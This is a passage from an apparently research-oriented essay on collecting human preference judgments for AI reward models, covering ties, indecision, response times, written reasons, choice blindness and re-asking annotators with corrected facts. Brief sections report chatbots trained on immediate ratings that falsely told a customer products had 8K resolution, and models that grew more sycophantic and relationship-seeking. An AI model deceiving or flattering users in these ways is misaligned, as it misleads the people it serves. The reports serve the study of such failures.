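Flanigan and Si call a person indifferent when $r$ is below some threshold, meaning that little is at stake either way. Their example is a runaway trolley that will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. When $r$ is large but $\kappa$ is small relative to $r$ ($|\kappa| < \tau r$ for some threshold $\tau$), the person is in conflict, as when the trolley will hit either their mother or a thousand strangers. A standard reward model keeps only $\kappa$, which can be close to zero in both cases.

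Ruth doesn't fit this definition of indifference, because accuracy and kindness both matter a lot to her. But $\tau$ can capture how she differs from Tom. Suppose that for both of them, accuracy contributes 0.5 in favour of A and kindness 0.5 in favour of B. The friendly sentence cuts B's total to 0.47, so $r$ is 0.97 and $\kappa$ is 0.03. If Ruth's $\tau$ is zero, any lead is enough, and she picks A+. If Tom's is 0.1, he needs a lead of at least 0.097, so he remains in conflict.

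Flanigan and Si also ran simulations in which people could report that they were undecided. This considerably reduced the number of comparisons needed to learn their priorities, even when a single option covered both indifference and conflict. An undecided response shows that the considerations nearly balance, which can't be seen from a forced choice between A and B. However, the simulated people behaved as the model assumes, and real people may choose the undecided option for other reasons.

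Cailloux and Destercke mention a proposal by the economists Danan and Ziegelmeyer to treat two options as incomparable for anyone who will pay a small amount to postpone the choice. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, since she would be happy with either option now. The test would be flawed for annotators, because someone unsure of the facts might also pay, as Ines might to get time to look up antibiotics.

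*Model-Rich Approaches to Eliciting Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) combined payment with the freedom to choose several options. Subjects saw 50 menus, each with two to four pairs of gift cards worth £20 a pair, and could choose as many pairs as they liked. At the end, the computer drew one menu at random. A subject who had chosen some of its pairs could take any one of them and keep a cash payment of £2.40, but switching to a pair they had not chosen cost £1.20. A subject who had chosen every pair received one at random, so choosing them all was safe only for someone who didn't mind which pair they got. In one version of the experiment, subjects could also put off choosing from a menu for 30p.

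The 138 subjects in the other version had to choose at least one pair every time. Gerasimou counted how many of each subject's 50 decisions he would have to discard to make the rest fit a single consistent ranking. The count was 15 or fewer for 100 subjects, and at least 25 for simulated subjects who chose at random. Of those 100 subjects, 83 had at least one tie in their ranking. A form that allowed only one choice would have recorded each of these ties as a preference.

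Some of the apparent ties may have been indecision, because these subjects couldn't postpone choosing and an undecided person might also tick several boxes. Across both versions, models that allow for incomplete rankings fit 57 of the 273 subjects best. For 36 of those 57, Gerasimou could separate indifference from indecision in their choices, which is evidence that the two states differ.

### Why people would rather flip a coin

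People may decline to choose for reasons other than indifference or conflict. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) studied this by asking participants which of two imaginary patients should receive a donated kidney. Participants were told each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents.

In the first study, 60 people had to pick a patient in each of 15 pairs, and 62 others could also choose to flip a coin. The forced group gave 751 of its 900 votes (83%) to the more popular patient in each pair. The other group cast 581 votes for the more popular patient, 74 for the less popular one and 275 for the coin. A developer would put the more popular patient's share at 89% by discarding the coin votes, or at 77% by splitting them equally. Both shares differ significantly from the forced group's 83%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71%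 of the coin votes would have gone to the more popular patient under a forced choice. Many people who chose the coin flip therefore leaned toward one patient but preferred not to act on it.

McElfresh and colleagues then turned possible reasons into models. Each participant answered 40 new comparisons. The researchers fitted every model to half of each person's answers and tested it on the other half. The table shows the number of people for whom each model did best, excluding 26 people in the coin group who never used the coin.

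| Model | The person wants to flip a coin when | Coin allowed (106 people) | Coin not allowed (132 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | The patients are close in value | 29 | 26 |
| Large difference | The patients are far apart in value | 11 | 31 |
| Both poor | Neither patient seems a good enough choice | 8 | 1 |
| Both good | Both patients seem strong choices | 22 | 1 |
| Conflict | Neither patient is better on every feature | 0 | 2 |
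| Standard choice model | No specific reason | 5 | 4 |
| Random choice | No specific reason | 1 | 6 |
| Neural network | No specific reason | 30 | 61 |

The common assumption that people decline to choose only when options are nearly equal fits some participants well but not all. The table is weaker evidence about people's other reasons for declining. Twenty answers per person is very little to fit a model with, and the researchers found it odd that the large-difference model did so well. The conflict model may have done poorly because it is crude. It predicts a coin flip whenever each patient has any advantage, so it would not fit someone who felt torn only when the advantages were large and evenly matched.

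When one patient had three drinks a week and the other had four, people who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but most people who were allowed to flip a coin did so. Lack of information about the patients can't explain the coin flips, because everyone saw only the same three facts. Some participants may have wanted to avoid responsibility, and others may have thought a coin was fairer. They could also see the difference in drinking but may have thought it no reason to deny someone a kidney. An annotator could likewise call a tie because she thinks a visible difference, such as one extra heading, shouldn't count.

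### What ties mean on public comparison sites

Ties are common where people can declare them. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, examined three sets of comparisons from Arena, about 160,000 in all, and found that 30% to 40% ended in a tie. Rating systems borrowed from chess treat a tie as a sign that two players are equally strong, so they move the two models' ratings closer together. When Tang and colleagues ignored ties in updating the ratings, predictions of later results, including ties, became 1% to 3% more accurate in relative terms. Dropping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference.

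The chance of a draw seemed to depend more on the question than on how close the two models' ratings were, which had little effect. GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 of the questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones.

Tang and colleagues suggest that on an easy or objective question both models probably give the same right answer. A draw then reflects a firm judgment that the two answers are equally good, even if one model is much better in general. But people often ask factual questions because they don't know the answer, and someone who can't tell which of two replies is correct may also declare a draw. The data don't distinguish these visitors from those who knew that both replies were right.

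Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found a much stronger link between ties and closeness. The median tie rate was 11.4% among pairs of models on the same site with at least 200 decisive votes (votes for one model or the other). It rose to 21.1% among pairs where the winner took no more than 60% of the decisive votes. Across all these pairs, the tie rate fell as the winning margin grew, with a correlation of −0.575.

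The two results are hard to compare directly. Lee measured closeness by the votes between two particular models, whereas Tang and colleagues used the gap between overall ratings, which pool each model's results against many opponents. The much lower tie rate in Lee's analysis also suggests that the data or the definition of a tie differed. Closely matched models could tie more often on average even if the question affects whether any one comparison is a tie more than the models' closeness does.

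How an analyst counts ties also affects the conclusions. Among the closest tenth of pairs, the estimated lead over an even split was at most 13.3 percentage points when Lee dropped ties and 10.5 when each tie counted as half a vote for each side. At those cut-offs, the number of judgments needed to detect the lead reliably rose from 186 to 300. Splitting the vote is a fair way to count Ruth's tie but a poor way to count Ines's, because Ines would choose A if she knew the medicine.

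### When to believe a stated confidence

Reports like "60% sure" can be taken at face value only if annotators who make them are right about 60% of the time. Forecasters call this property calibration. A developer can check it for factual claims by including some whose truth is already known. If 75% of the known claims that an annotator rates as 60% likely are true, the developer can read that annotator's future 60% ratings as 75%.

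Payment can encourage honest reports. Under a proper scoring rule, an annotator expects to earn most by stating the probability she actually believes. One such rule uses the Brier score, named after an American meteorologist who proposed it in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. If $q$ is the stated probability that a claim is true, and $x$ is 1 if it turns out to be true and 0 if not, the annotator might receive

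$$\text{payment in dollars} = 1 - (x - q)^2$$

Suppose Ines is 60% sure that A is correct. If she reports 60%, she expects to earn 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = $0.76. She would expect $0.67 if she exaggerated to 90%, and $0.75 if she said 50%. Because small distortions reduce her expected earnings so little, a developer who wants precise numbers has to increase the payments. But the rule also rewards research, since Ines earns a full dollar if she looks up the answer and reports it with certainty.

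No such rule works for Tom's priorities, because no later outcome will show the correct weight for kindness. Paying him to match other annotators would only encourage him to guess what they think. Gerasimou's subjects had a reason to be honest about what they wanted because they took the gift cards home. Annotators usually judge answers to other people's questions and aren't affected by the result.

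In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from the same problem, that a preference has no true label to check it against. They suggest paying annotators according to how often they repeat their choices when the same pair comes up twice. In their model, an annotator either judges a pair carefully or picks at random, so consistency indicates effort. They show that, as the number of checks grows, pay that rises steadily with measured consistency approaches the ideal contract faster than a single bonus for passing a threshold.

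This may well reduce careless clicking, but it doesn't reward honest doubt. Tom would lose money for wavering over a hard choice, and could avoid this by following a simple rule, such as always choosing the shorter answer. Joe, who always clicks on the left, would be perfectly consistent unless the form swapped the positions of the answers.

### Response times

Developers can also infer strength of preference from how long people take to choose. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) cites psychological research showing that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. For example, someone who strongly dislikes a product skips past it quickly. Recording response times takes little effort and requires no extra question.

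The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person's leaning moves about at random but drifts towards the better option at an average speed $v$. The drift represents the difference in worth. When the leaning reaches a boundary at $b$ the person picks A, and when it reaches $-b$ the person picks B. The chance of picking A is then

$$P(\text{picks A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2bv}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with $2bv$ as the difference in scores. The average decision time is $(b/v)\tanh(bv)$, which is longest when $v$ is near zero.

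Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this to find the average preference of a mixed group. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A with a drift of 1, the other 40% prefer B with a drift of 2, and $b$ is 1 for everyone. The average drift is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so on average the group favours B. Yet A wins about 54% of the votes, because votes don't record how strongly each annotator prefers an option. The stronger preference of B's supporters is reflected in their response times, which average 0.48 units compared with 0.76 for A's supporters.

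Echenique and colleagues weight each vote by how long it took, with quick votes counting for more. They prove that the weighted average approaches the true average preference as votes accumulate, even if each person votes only once and anonymously. The method worked on simulated data and on an experiment in which people chose between money now and more money later. Standard preference datasets don't yet record response times. The proof also assumes that everyone has the same boundary, but some annotators are more cautious and would take longer over every pair.

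Kaufmann and colleagues tried to use response times in MultiPref to measure the strength of annotators' preferences. They compared times only within each annotator's own work and among texts of similar length, since people read at different speeds and long answers take longer. Response time was still not a useful signal of strength. They suspect that the form's extra questions about reasons and categories obscured the time spent on the choice itself.

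A slow answer may also mean someone has no settled preference. In Gerasimou's experiment, subjects who took longer on average were less consistent (a correlation of 0.41 between time and the number of decisions that had to be discarded). He suggests they may have lacked clear preferences or been prone to second thoughts, or that more able subjects were faster and more consistent.

Even a clean measurement of response time would mix factual and value uncertainty, as a confidence slider does. Ines is slow because she is trying to remember what antibiotics do, and Tom is slow because he is weighing accuracy against kindness. An annotator who is wrongly certain about the medicine is quick, so giving faster votes more weight would make her mistake count for more. Timing might be more informative on a two-part form, where the developer could time each person separately on the question about antibiotics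 and the questions about strength.

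## Written reasons and records of how annotators read

A slow choice or a rating of "slightly better" shows that an annotator hesitated, and a written explanation may show why. For example, "I think B is wrong about antibiotics" expresses a factual belief, while "B is kinder" names a quality the annotator cares about.

Written reasons can also reveal a confident mistake. If the annotator who is wrongly sure that antibiotics cure flu writes "B suggests a treatment that works", a developer who knows they don't can discount her vote without discounting Karim's.

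Forms collect reasons as free text or from a fixed menu. Free text lets Tom explain that he nearly chose B, but somebody then has to interpret what he wrote. Menu answers are quicker to give and easy to count, but a menu that allows only one answer would make Tom choose between accuracy and kindness when his difficulty was that both mattered.

The timing of the written reason also matters, because an annotator who has already chosen has a decision to defend. Writing the reason first avoids this but may change the choice, since someone who has just written that accuracy matters may feel bound to pick A. A developer could measure this effect by asking a random half of annotators for their reasons before they choose and the other half after.

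### The HelpSteer justifications

HelpSteer2-Preference contains 24,698 justifications, which average about four sentences each. Annotators explained each comparison in a free-text box, with few rules about what to write.

Wang and colleagues wanted every justification to state a preference, such as "Response 1 is better", and dropped the 7.6% that didn't. Some of these called the two answers equal, although the form had no option for a tie, and others listed strengths and weaknesses without choosing. Ruth and Tom might well write justifications like these, so the filter probably removed some of the best evidence of indifference and indecision.

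The researchers then had a language model classify one justification per pair by topic. It classified 61.4% as discussing correctness or completeness, but only 16.0% as discussing the answers' truthfulness. The 16.0% is probably closer to the share that involved a factual claim. Only 5.9% mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness, and 0.5% mentioned empathy. Wang and colleagues think stylistic remarks were rare because their guidelines kept annotators focused on substance. But annotators may also have learned from the guidelines which reasons to write down. Someone who picked an answer for its warmth, but knew that correctness was supposed to come first, might call it "more complete".

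The successor dataset has stricter rules. The guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* required annotators to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words, begin with a set phrase and avoid first-person statements such as "I think that". Ines would have to change "I think A is right about antibiotics" to "A is right about antibiotics", which is what a doctor would write. Annotators were also told to skip requests for medical advice, so they would probably never have judged the flu question.

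### Training on reasons

Wang and colleagues used the HelpSteer2-Preference justifications to train a model that explains its comparison of two answers and names the better one. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a similar model trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0. The researchers suggest that models are better at learning on their own why one answer is better than they are at learning it from people's explanations. They caution that the dataset was small (about 6,600 pairs) and that annotators wrote their explanations in whatever form they liked.

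Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) got better results in *RLBFF* by breaking reasons into parts. They used a language model to turn longer comments that HelpSteer3 annotators had written about individual answers into principles with a yes or no verdict, such as "accuracy of information: yes". A reward model trained to judge one principle at a time scored 76.3 on JudgeBench, which tests whether models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers scored 68.9. Much of the gain depended on giving the new model a suitable principle for each type of question. It scored only 70.9 when the principle was always accuracy.

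Of the 1.2 million principles extracted in this study, the researchers kept about 100,000, each of which had a close match in the comments of every other annotator on the same answer. This filtering removes many misreadings, but it also removes values that only one annotator mentions. If only Karim wrote about kindness, the reward model would not be trained on it.

Reasons may also add little beyond what simpler methods achieve. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three people compared the behaviour of trained systems without knowing which was which. Adding reasons to ordinary preference training raised the systems' scores from 33% to 65% in one setting and from 23% to 67% in another. Adding only a regularisation term, a standard way to reduce overfitting, did about as well as adding both the term and the reasons.

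All these experiments measured how well the trained model or system performed. Reasons that don't improve a reward model's accuracy could still help a developer identify which votes rest on a mistake.

### How people read before they choose

Annotators' reading behaviour offers evidence that doesn't depend on what they say about themselves. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded this behaviour in *Tracing How Annotators Think* by blurring the text on the screen, so that people had to move the mouse over words to read them. Their 300 participants each compared ten pairs of answers, with three people assigned to every pair. After each choice, participants picked a reason from a menu: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful or other.

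In 54% of trials, participants went back to the prompt or an answer. Annotators who agreed with each other re-read more often (p = 0.001). Those who disagreed switched between the two answers more often (p = 0.002), which de Langis and colleagues interpret as indecision, and read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315.

Ines and Tom might both switch between the answers, but for different reasons. A word-by-word record of their reading could in principle distinguish them, because Ines would linger over the sentences about antibiotics, while Tom would move between those and the sympathetic ones. The menu could also help, since someone who switches repeatedly and then picks "more accurate" was probably unsure of a fact. But "more helpful" could cover almost any reason, factual or not.

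De Langis and colleagues also looked at whether people who gave the same reason agreed more often, and report a link that falls just short of significance (p = 0.055). However, their test has four degrees of freedom, as expected if it compared agreement rates across the five reasons annotators could choose from. Comparing people who gave the same reason with people who gave different ones would give one degree of freedom. The result may therefore mean only that agreement varied with the reason chosen.

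Participants often skipped the ends of answers, especially answers they rejected. This may be the most useful finding for separating facts from values. In the flu example, B's suggestion about antibiotics comes at the end. An annotator who stopped early could write "B is kinder" without knowing that B contained a medical claim. Her reason would match Karim's, but she might change her vote if she read the last line.

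### Comparing reasons with conclusions

When several judges give reasons, a developer can check whether those who disagree about the verdict also reason differently. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, sort content-moderation cases this way, where the verdict is whether to keep or remove a post. They took 600 items from a dataset of hate-speech labels from human annotators and measured how much the annotators had disagreed about each item, from 0 to 1.

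The reasons in this study came from a language model, not from the human annotators. Five copies of the model, each prompted to take a different perspective, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, wrote a reason and a verdict for each item. The researchers measured the similarity of the reasons with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts on similar subjects tend to have similar lists. The table gives the mean human disagreement in each of the four categories.

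| | Models' reasons similar | Models' reasons different |
|---|---|---|
| Models' verdicts agree | 0.638 (24 items) | 0.351 (118 items) |
| Models' verdicts disagree | 0.782 (76 items) | 0.751 (382 items) |

Wawer and Chudziak suggest that judges who reason alike but reach different verdicts probably understand the case the same way but weigh values differently. They would send such cases to a person. When both reasons and verdicts differ, they suspect that the case is ambiguous and would look for more context first.

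Human disagreement was clearly higher where the models' verdicts disagreed, but it differed by only 0.031 between the two categories meant to separate value conflict from ambiguity. Even a large difference would not show what people disagreed about, because the score measures only how much they disagreed.

The flu example suggests that similarity between reasons could even be misleading. "B is right about antibiotics" and "B is wrong about antibiotics" use nearly the same words, so an embedding may treat them as similar reasons. The scheme would then classify a factual dispute as a conflict of values. Karim's "B is kinder" and his colleague's "A is accurate" look quite different, so a developer following the scheme would seek more context, although both men already know all the relevant facts. A developer therefore needs to know what each reason claims, as well as how much it resembles the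 others.

### Labelling reasons as factual, evaluative or mixed

A simple procedure for labelling what reasons claim could have five steps:

1. Hide the votes from the coders, so that they judge only the words.
2. Split each reason into separate claims. "A is accurate but cold" contains two.
3. Label a claim factual if looking something up could show that it is false. Label it evaluative if it treats a quality that any reader can see, such as warmth or length, as a merit or a fault.
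4. Label the whole reason mixed if it contains both kinds of claim, or if it depends on a word like "harmful" that could be either. Mark it uninformative if it contains neither.
5. Check the factual claims against a reliable source, and note any doubt the annotator expressed.

Applied to the flu annotators, the procedure might give these results:

| Annotator | Written reason | Label | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
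| Ines | "I think A is right about antibiotics, but I'm not sure." | Factual | True, but doubtful |
| Tom | "A is right about antibiotics, but so cold that I nearly chose B." | Mixed | True, and torn |
| Ruth | "B's kindness makes up for its mistake about antibiotics." | Mixed | True, and balanced |
| Karim | "B is kinder." | Evaluative | No factual claim |
| Joe | "Better answer." | Uninformative | |
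| Annotator who is wrongly sure | "B suggests a treatment that works." | Factual | False |

The labels apply only to what people wrote. An annotator who gives a factual reason still assumes that accuracy matters, and Karim's reason doesn't show whether he noticed B's error. If two annotators make contradictory factual claims, they disagree about the facts. If they accept the same facts but vote differently, their values are more likely to be the cause. If one of them doesn't mention the facts, the developer has to ask about them.

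To check the coding, two coders should separately label the same sample of reasons. Suppose they agree on 80% of the reasons, and each labels 50% factual, 30% evaluative and 20% mixed. They would agree on 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% by chance, so Cohen's kappa is (0.80 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 0.68. They should then discuss the reasons they labelled differently and make the rules more precise. High agreement shows only that the coders apply the rules in the same way, so it also helps to ask some annotators whether the labels fit what they meant.

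If a model does the coding, people need to check its work. In the *RLBFF* study, three volunteers checked 126 extracted principles against the original comments. Most of the volunteers agreed with the model's reading in 88.9% of cases, although they agreed only moderately with one another (Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.447).

Counting keywords is riskier. Wang and colleagues found words related to correctness in 12.9% of the HelpSteer2-Preference justifications they analysed, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* gives 67.7% for the same dataset and word list.

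### Reasons made up after the choice

Careful coding of written reasons is of little use if people don't know why they chose as they did. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977. Shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position, and they explained their choices by differences that didn't exist. Joe could likewise choose the response on the left because of its position and write a sensible reason that had nothing to do with it.

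In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In a later study of moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

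Wu tried the same trick on preference judgments by fifty people, who each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. Four times, Wu showed each person an answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked for their reason. They did not report the swap in 91% of cases.

That figure probably overstates how often they were fooled. A swap counted as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that the answer shown was not the one they had picked. Some participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and 40% showed some form of awareness of the swaps. The page also showed only one answer, so a form that keeps both answers and the original choice in view should cause less confusion.

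Factual reasons can also be unreliable. One participant chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. A coder would have recorded a factual reason and a false belief, but the participant may have formed that belief only after seeing the page.

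Models' explanations can be unreliable too. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. DeepSeek-R1 accepted this false claim 1.5% of the time when the conversation still included its earlier reasoning, but 51.7% of the time when it included only its choice. Six of the models almost always objected in both conditions.

But a developer can test a factual reason by correcting the fact and asking again. Suppose the annotator who chose B for its antibiotics learns that they don't act on flu viruses. If she switches to A, her vote depended on that belief, even if she thought of the reason only afterwards. If she accepts the correction and still prefers B, her vote depended on something else. Karim's reason contains no error to correct, but a developer can test it by adding a kind sentence to A and seeing whether he switches.

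## Changing the information and asking again

When annotators gave no reason for their first choice, a developer can also correct a fact and ask the question again. But a changed choice doesn't prove that the first one depended on the fact. People often answer the same question differently the second time, and some may take the correction as a hint about which answer the developer wants. To rule out these explanations, the developer has to compare people who saw the corrected fact with people who answered again without seeing it.

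### Four groups

For the flu answers, the test could work like this:

1. Several hundred annotators compare the two answers in the usual way, among many other pairs.
2. The developer divides them at random into four groups.
3. At least 20 pairs later, everyone compares the flu answers again, with one change for each group. In every group, the answers swap positions for half of the people.
4. Everyone then states whether antibiotics act on flu viruses.
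5. The developer counts the switches in each group, keeping moves towards A separate from moves towards B.

| Group | What changes the second time | What switching suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Nothing | No settled preference |
| Rewording | The answers make the same claims in different words | A preference built on the spot |
| Endorsement | Doctors recommend A in a note but give no reason | Deference |
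| Fact | Doctors explain in a note that antibiotics don't act on flu viruses | A missing or false belief |

Suppose each group contains 100 people who first chose B, and 15 of them move to A in the repeat group, 18 in the rewording group, 25 in the endorsement group and 60 in the fact group. The fact therefore moved 35 more people than the endorsement alone. This is a cautious estimate of how many votes depended on the medical facts, because someone like Ines could reasonably take the doctors' recommendation as evidence that A is correct. Forty people in the fact group still choose B. Their answers about antibiotics show which of them didn't believe the note. The rest know the medical facts and prefer B anyway, as Karim does.

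These figures describe groups, not individuals. Of the 60 people who moved, about 25 would probably have moved because of the endorsement alone, but nobody can tell which 25. Ines wouldn't move, because her first guess was right. But about half of the people who guessed, as she did, will have picked B, so their doubt still shows up in the total.

Published experiments cover parts of this design, though often with ratings or labels instead of choices between chat answers.

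### Supplying the facts

Findeis and colleagues built a tool that looks up facts for AI judges rather than people. It splits each answer into single claims, rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, searches the web, and has a language model decide whether the results support the claim. The judge sees these findings before choosing an answer.

They tested the tool on the long answers with planted errors. Their human annotators had picked the more factual answer in about 77% of the cases they didn't call a tie. With a minimal prompt, GPT-4o picked the right answer 63% of the time without the tool and 81% with it. With a longer prompt that had the model write its own answer first, the figures were 78% and 80%, respectively.

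The longer prompt contained no facts about the topic, yet it helped almost as much as the web search. GPT-4o presumably already had much of the information it needed but hadn't used it. An annotator may also switch to the right answer because a note about antibiotics made her read more carefully, even if she already knew the facts in it. Adding a fifth group, told only to check the medical claims again, would let us measure how many of the switches come from closer attention.

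The experiment provides little evidence about values, because Findeis and colleagues mainly used pairs on which experts agree and avoided contentious topics. They also didn't report giving the tool's findings to human annotators.

*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested the effect of giving crowdworkers extra information. Workers rated how closely two words were related, or how toxic an online comment was, by marking a range of ratings they would accept. A wide range meant that a worker was unsure, and ranges with little overlap meant that workers disagreed. One group saw only the words or the comment, while another also saw a sentence using each word or the post that the comment replied to. For the 10% of items that had produced the widest ranges, this context narrowed the ranges by 21.4% for words and 25.7% for comments.

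That tenth was only five items per task, and items picked for an extreme score usually score less extremely the second time. A third group, which got new guidelines instead of context, provides a partial check, because the same items would have drifted back towards the average for that group too. Its ranges didn't narrow significantly.

Across all items, context slightly increased disagreement between workers, by 2.06% for words and 3.54% for comments, but neither increase was significant by the researchers' standard. Chen and Zhang suggest that once people knew a comment's setting, they may have discovered that they disagreed about what "toxic" means. The same could happen with flu. If a hundred hesitant guessers all learn the medical facts, some may settle firmly on A and others on B, and the vote could be as split as before.

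### Showing the consequences first

Sometimes the missing fact is what will happen after someone follows the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, have evaluators see a simulated outcome before they give feedback, which they call hindsight. In simplified form, they compare two estimates of how good a conversation was for the user:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

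Here $s$ is the state of the world, $U(s)$ is how much the user eventually benefits in that state, and $b$ is what the evaluator believes after reading the conversation. $P$ is a simulator's probability estimate, which doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed. $U$ is the same on both sides, so any gap between the two expected utilities comes from beliefs. Both sides use the same expected-utility rule as before, but the second has better-informed probabilities.

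Their main experiment used shopping advice. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying something unsuitable scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product cost $400 scored 0.8.

Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after the simulated purchase. With the first, satisfaction rose while the real score fell below zero. With the second, the average real score ended above zero. In one example, a customer wanted an 8K television, but none of the three models had that resolution. The first chatbot falsely claimed that two of them did, while the second said that none did.

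The language model Llama 3.1 70B was the evaluator in training and also simulated the outcomes, so the result shows what an AI judge rewards with and without hindsight. Liang and colleagues also ran an online study in which people got better outcomes from the hindsight-trained chatbot and were more satisfied with it. This supports the method, although the study compared two chatbots and did not ask the same person twice about the same pair of answers.

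Outcomes are harder to present fairly in the flu case. Most people recover from flu without antibiotics, so a story about a patient who took them and felt better a week later would strengthen the false belief that they treat flu. Annotators would need to see how patients fare with and without antibiotics. The simulated outcomes could also reflect this misconception. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's mistakes give the chatbot no incentive to lie, because nothing the chatbot says can change the simulated outcome. But those mistakes would still mislead the annotator.

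Hindsight might be most useful for behaviour that people enjoy at the time. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on the PRISM ratings and invited 530 of the original participants back two years later to talk to them without knowing which model was which. Participants preferred the newly trained models, which had also become more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. The researchers worry about the long-term effects, which participants could not see when they gave their ratings. Ratings given straight after a chat can't show which participants would still want a flattering model after learning what it does to people.

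### Letting annotators argue

Annotators can also supply one another with facts. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, recruited 316 crowdworkers to discuss cases on which they had disagreed. One task was to judge whether a product review was sarcastic. The other, which came with a written definition, was to judge whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. Each group of three included one dissenter. After two rounds of text chat, each worker privately chose one of the two labels or declared the case irresolvable.

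The study had the kind of control the flu test needs. One group of 24 workers looked at their cases again without discussing them, and another group of 26 did the same but also saw how others had voted. The researchers knew the right answer for 25 of the sentences about people and places. On these, only the workers who had a discussion became significantly more accurate, so looking again wasn't enough, even for workers who knew they had been outvoted. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers left out answers that workers had changed to "irresolvable". If most of those answers had been wrong, leaving them out would raise accuracy even if nobody had learned anything.

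Groups were less likely to reach agreement when their members blamed the disagreement on subjectivity, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence. If everyone in a group called the case subjective, the odds of agreement were about a ninth of what they were if nobody did. But workers gave these reasons after the discussion, and some may have called the case subjective because they had just failed to agree. The reasons therefore may not reliably identify value disagreements.

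Agreement doesn't show that a dispute was factual either. Workers initially disagreed more about sarcasm than about places, yet discussion resolved both kinds of case about equally often. Groups can also agree on a wrong answer. Among groups that reached agreement, those that thought a case needed expertise were less likely to be right. Five laypeople discussing antibiotics could easily talk one another into a common misconception.

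A dissenter may also give in without being convinced. About half of the groups that began with two against one ended with the majority's view, and the rest stayed divided or adopted the dissenter's view. Schaekermann and colleagues take this even split as evidence against groupthink, but it doesn't show how many of the dissenters who changed their votes were convinced. The bonus may have added to the pressure, since workers earned it only if everyone in the group chose the correct answer. A developer could check by having each person vote again alone a week later and name the fact that persuaded them.

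In Chen and Zhang's study, small groups discussed their disagreements and proposed guidelines, one of which was that criticism of policies, as opposed to people, isn't toxic. New workers given these guidelines disagreed 22.2% less about the most disputed word pairs and 11.2% less about the most disputed comments. But the rule about policies specifies which value to apply rather than supplying a missing fact. A developer who wants to know what annotators value should keep new facts and new rules in separate groups.

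### Repeating and rewording the question

Political scientists and psychologists have studied the other two groups, repeat and rewording, for decades, and Ghafouri and colleagues draw on two of their findings. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated, and concluded that many of them had no opinion to report. The term "non-attitudes" originally referred to such answers. In 1995 Paul Slovic argued that people often have no ranking in mind until someone asks, and then construct one from whatever seems relevant. A constructed preference reveals something about what a person cares about, but a different wording can bring other considerations to mind and reverse it. For example, the same treatment sounds better when described as having a 90% survival rate than a 10% death rate.

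Without a repeat group, which sees the same wording twice, the effect of rewording is hard to tell apart from the lack of an opinion. Someone with no opinion will also give different answers to two wordings, so rewording has an effect of its own only if it causes more switching than plain repetition.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for plain repetition in PRISM, where some participants happened to rate the same exchange more than once. They started with 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had rated replies to very similar prompts. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Only 65 of the 136 had the same prompt and exactly the same reply, and in 44 the reply also came from the same model. The researchers sorted these 44 by hand:

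| Type | Cases | Example | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A reply that agrees with a political statement | 63 and 85 |

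The 44 cases can't show how often people contradict themselves, because each had to contain a gap of at least 15 points to be selected. The 57% that count as non-attitudes are a share of the inconsistent ratings, not of all ratings.

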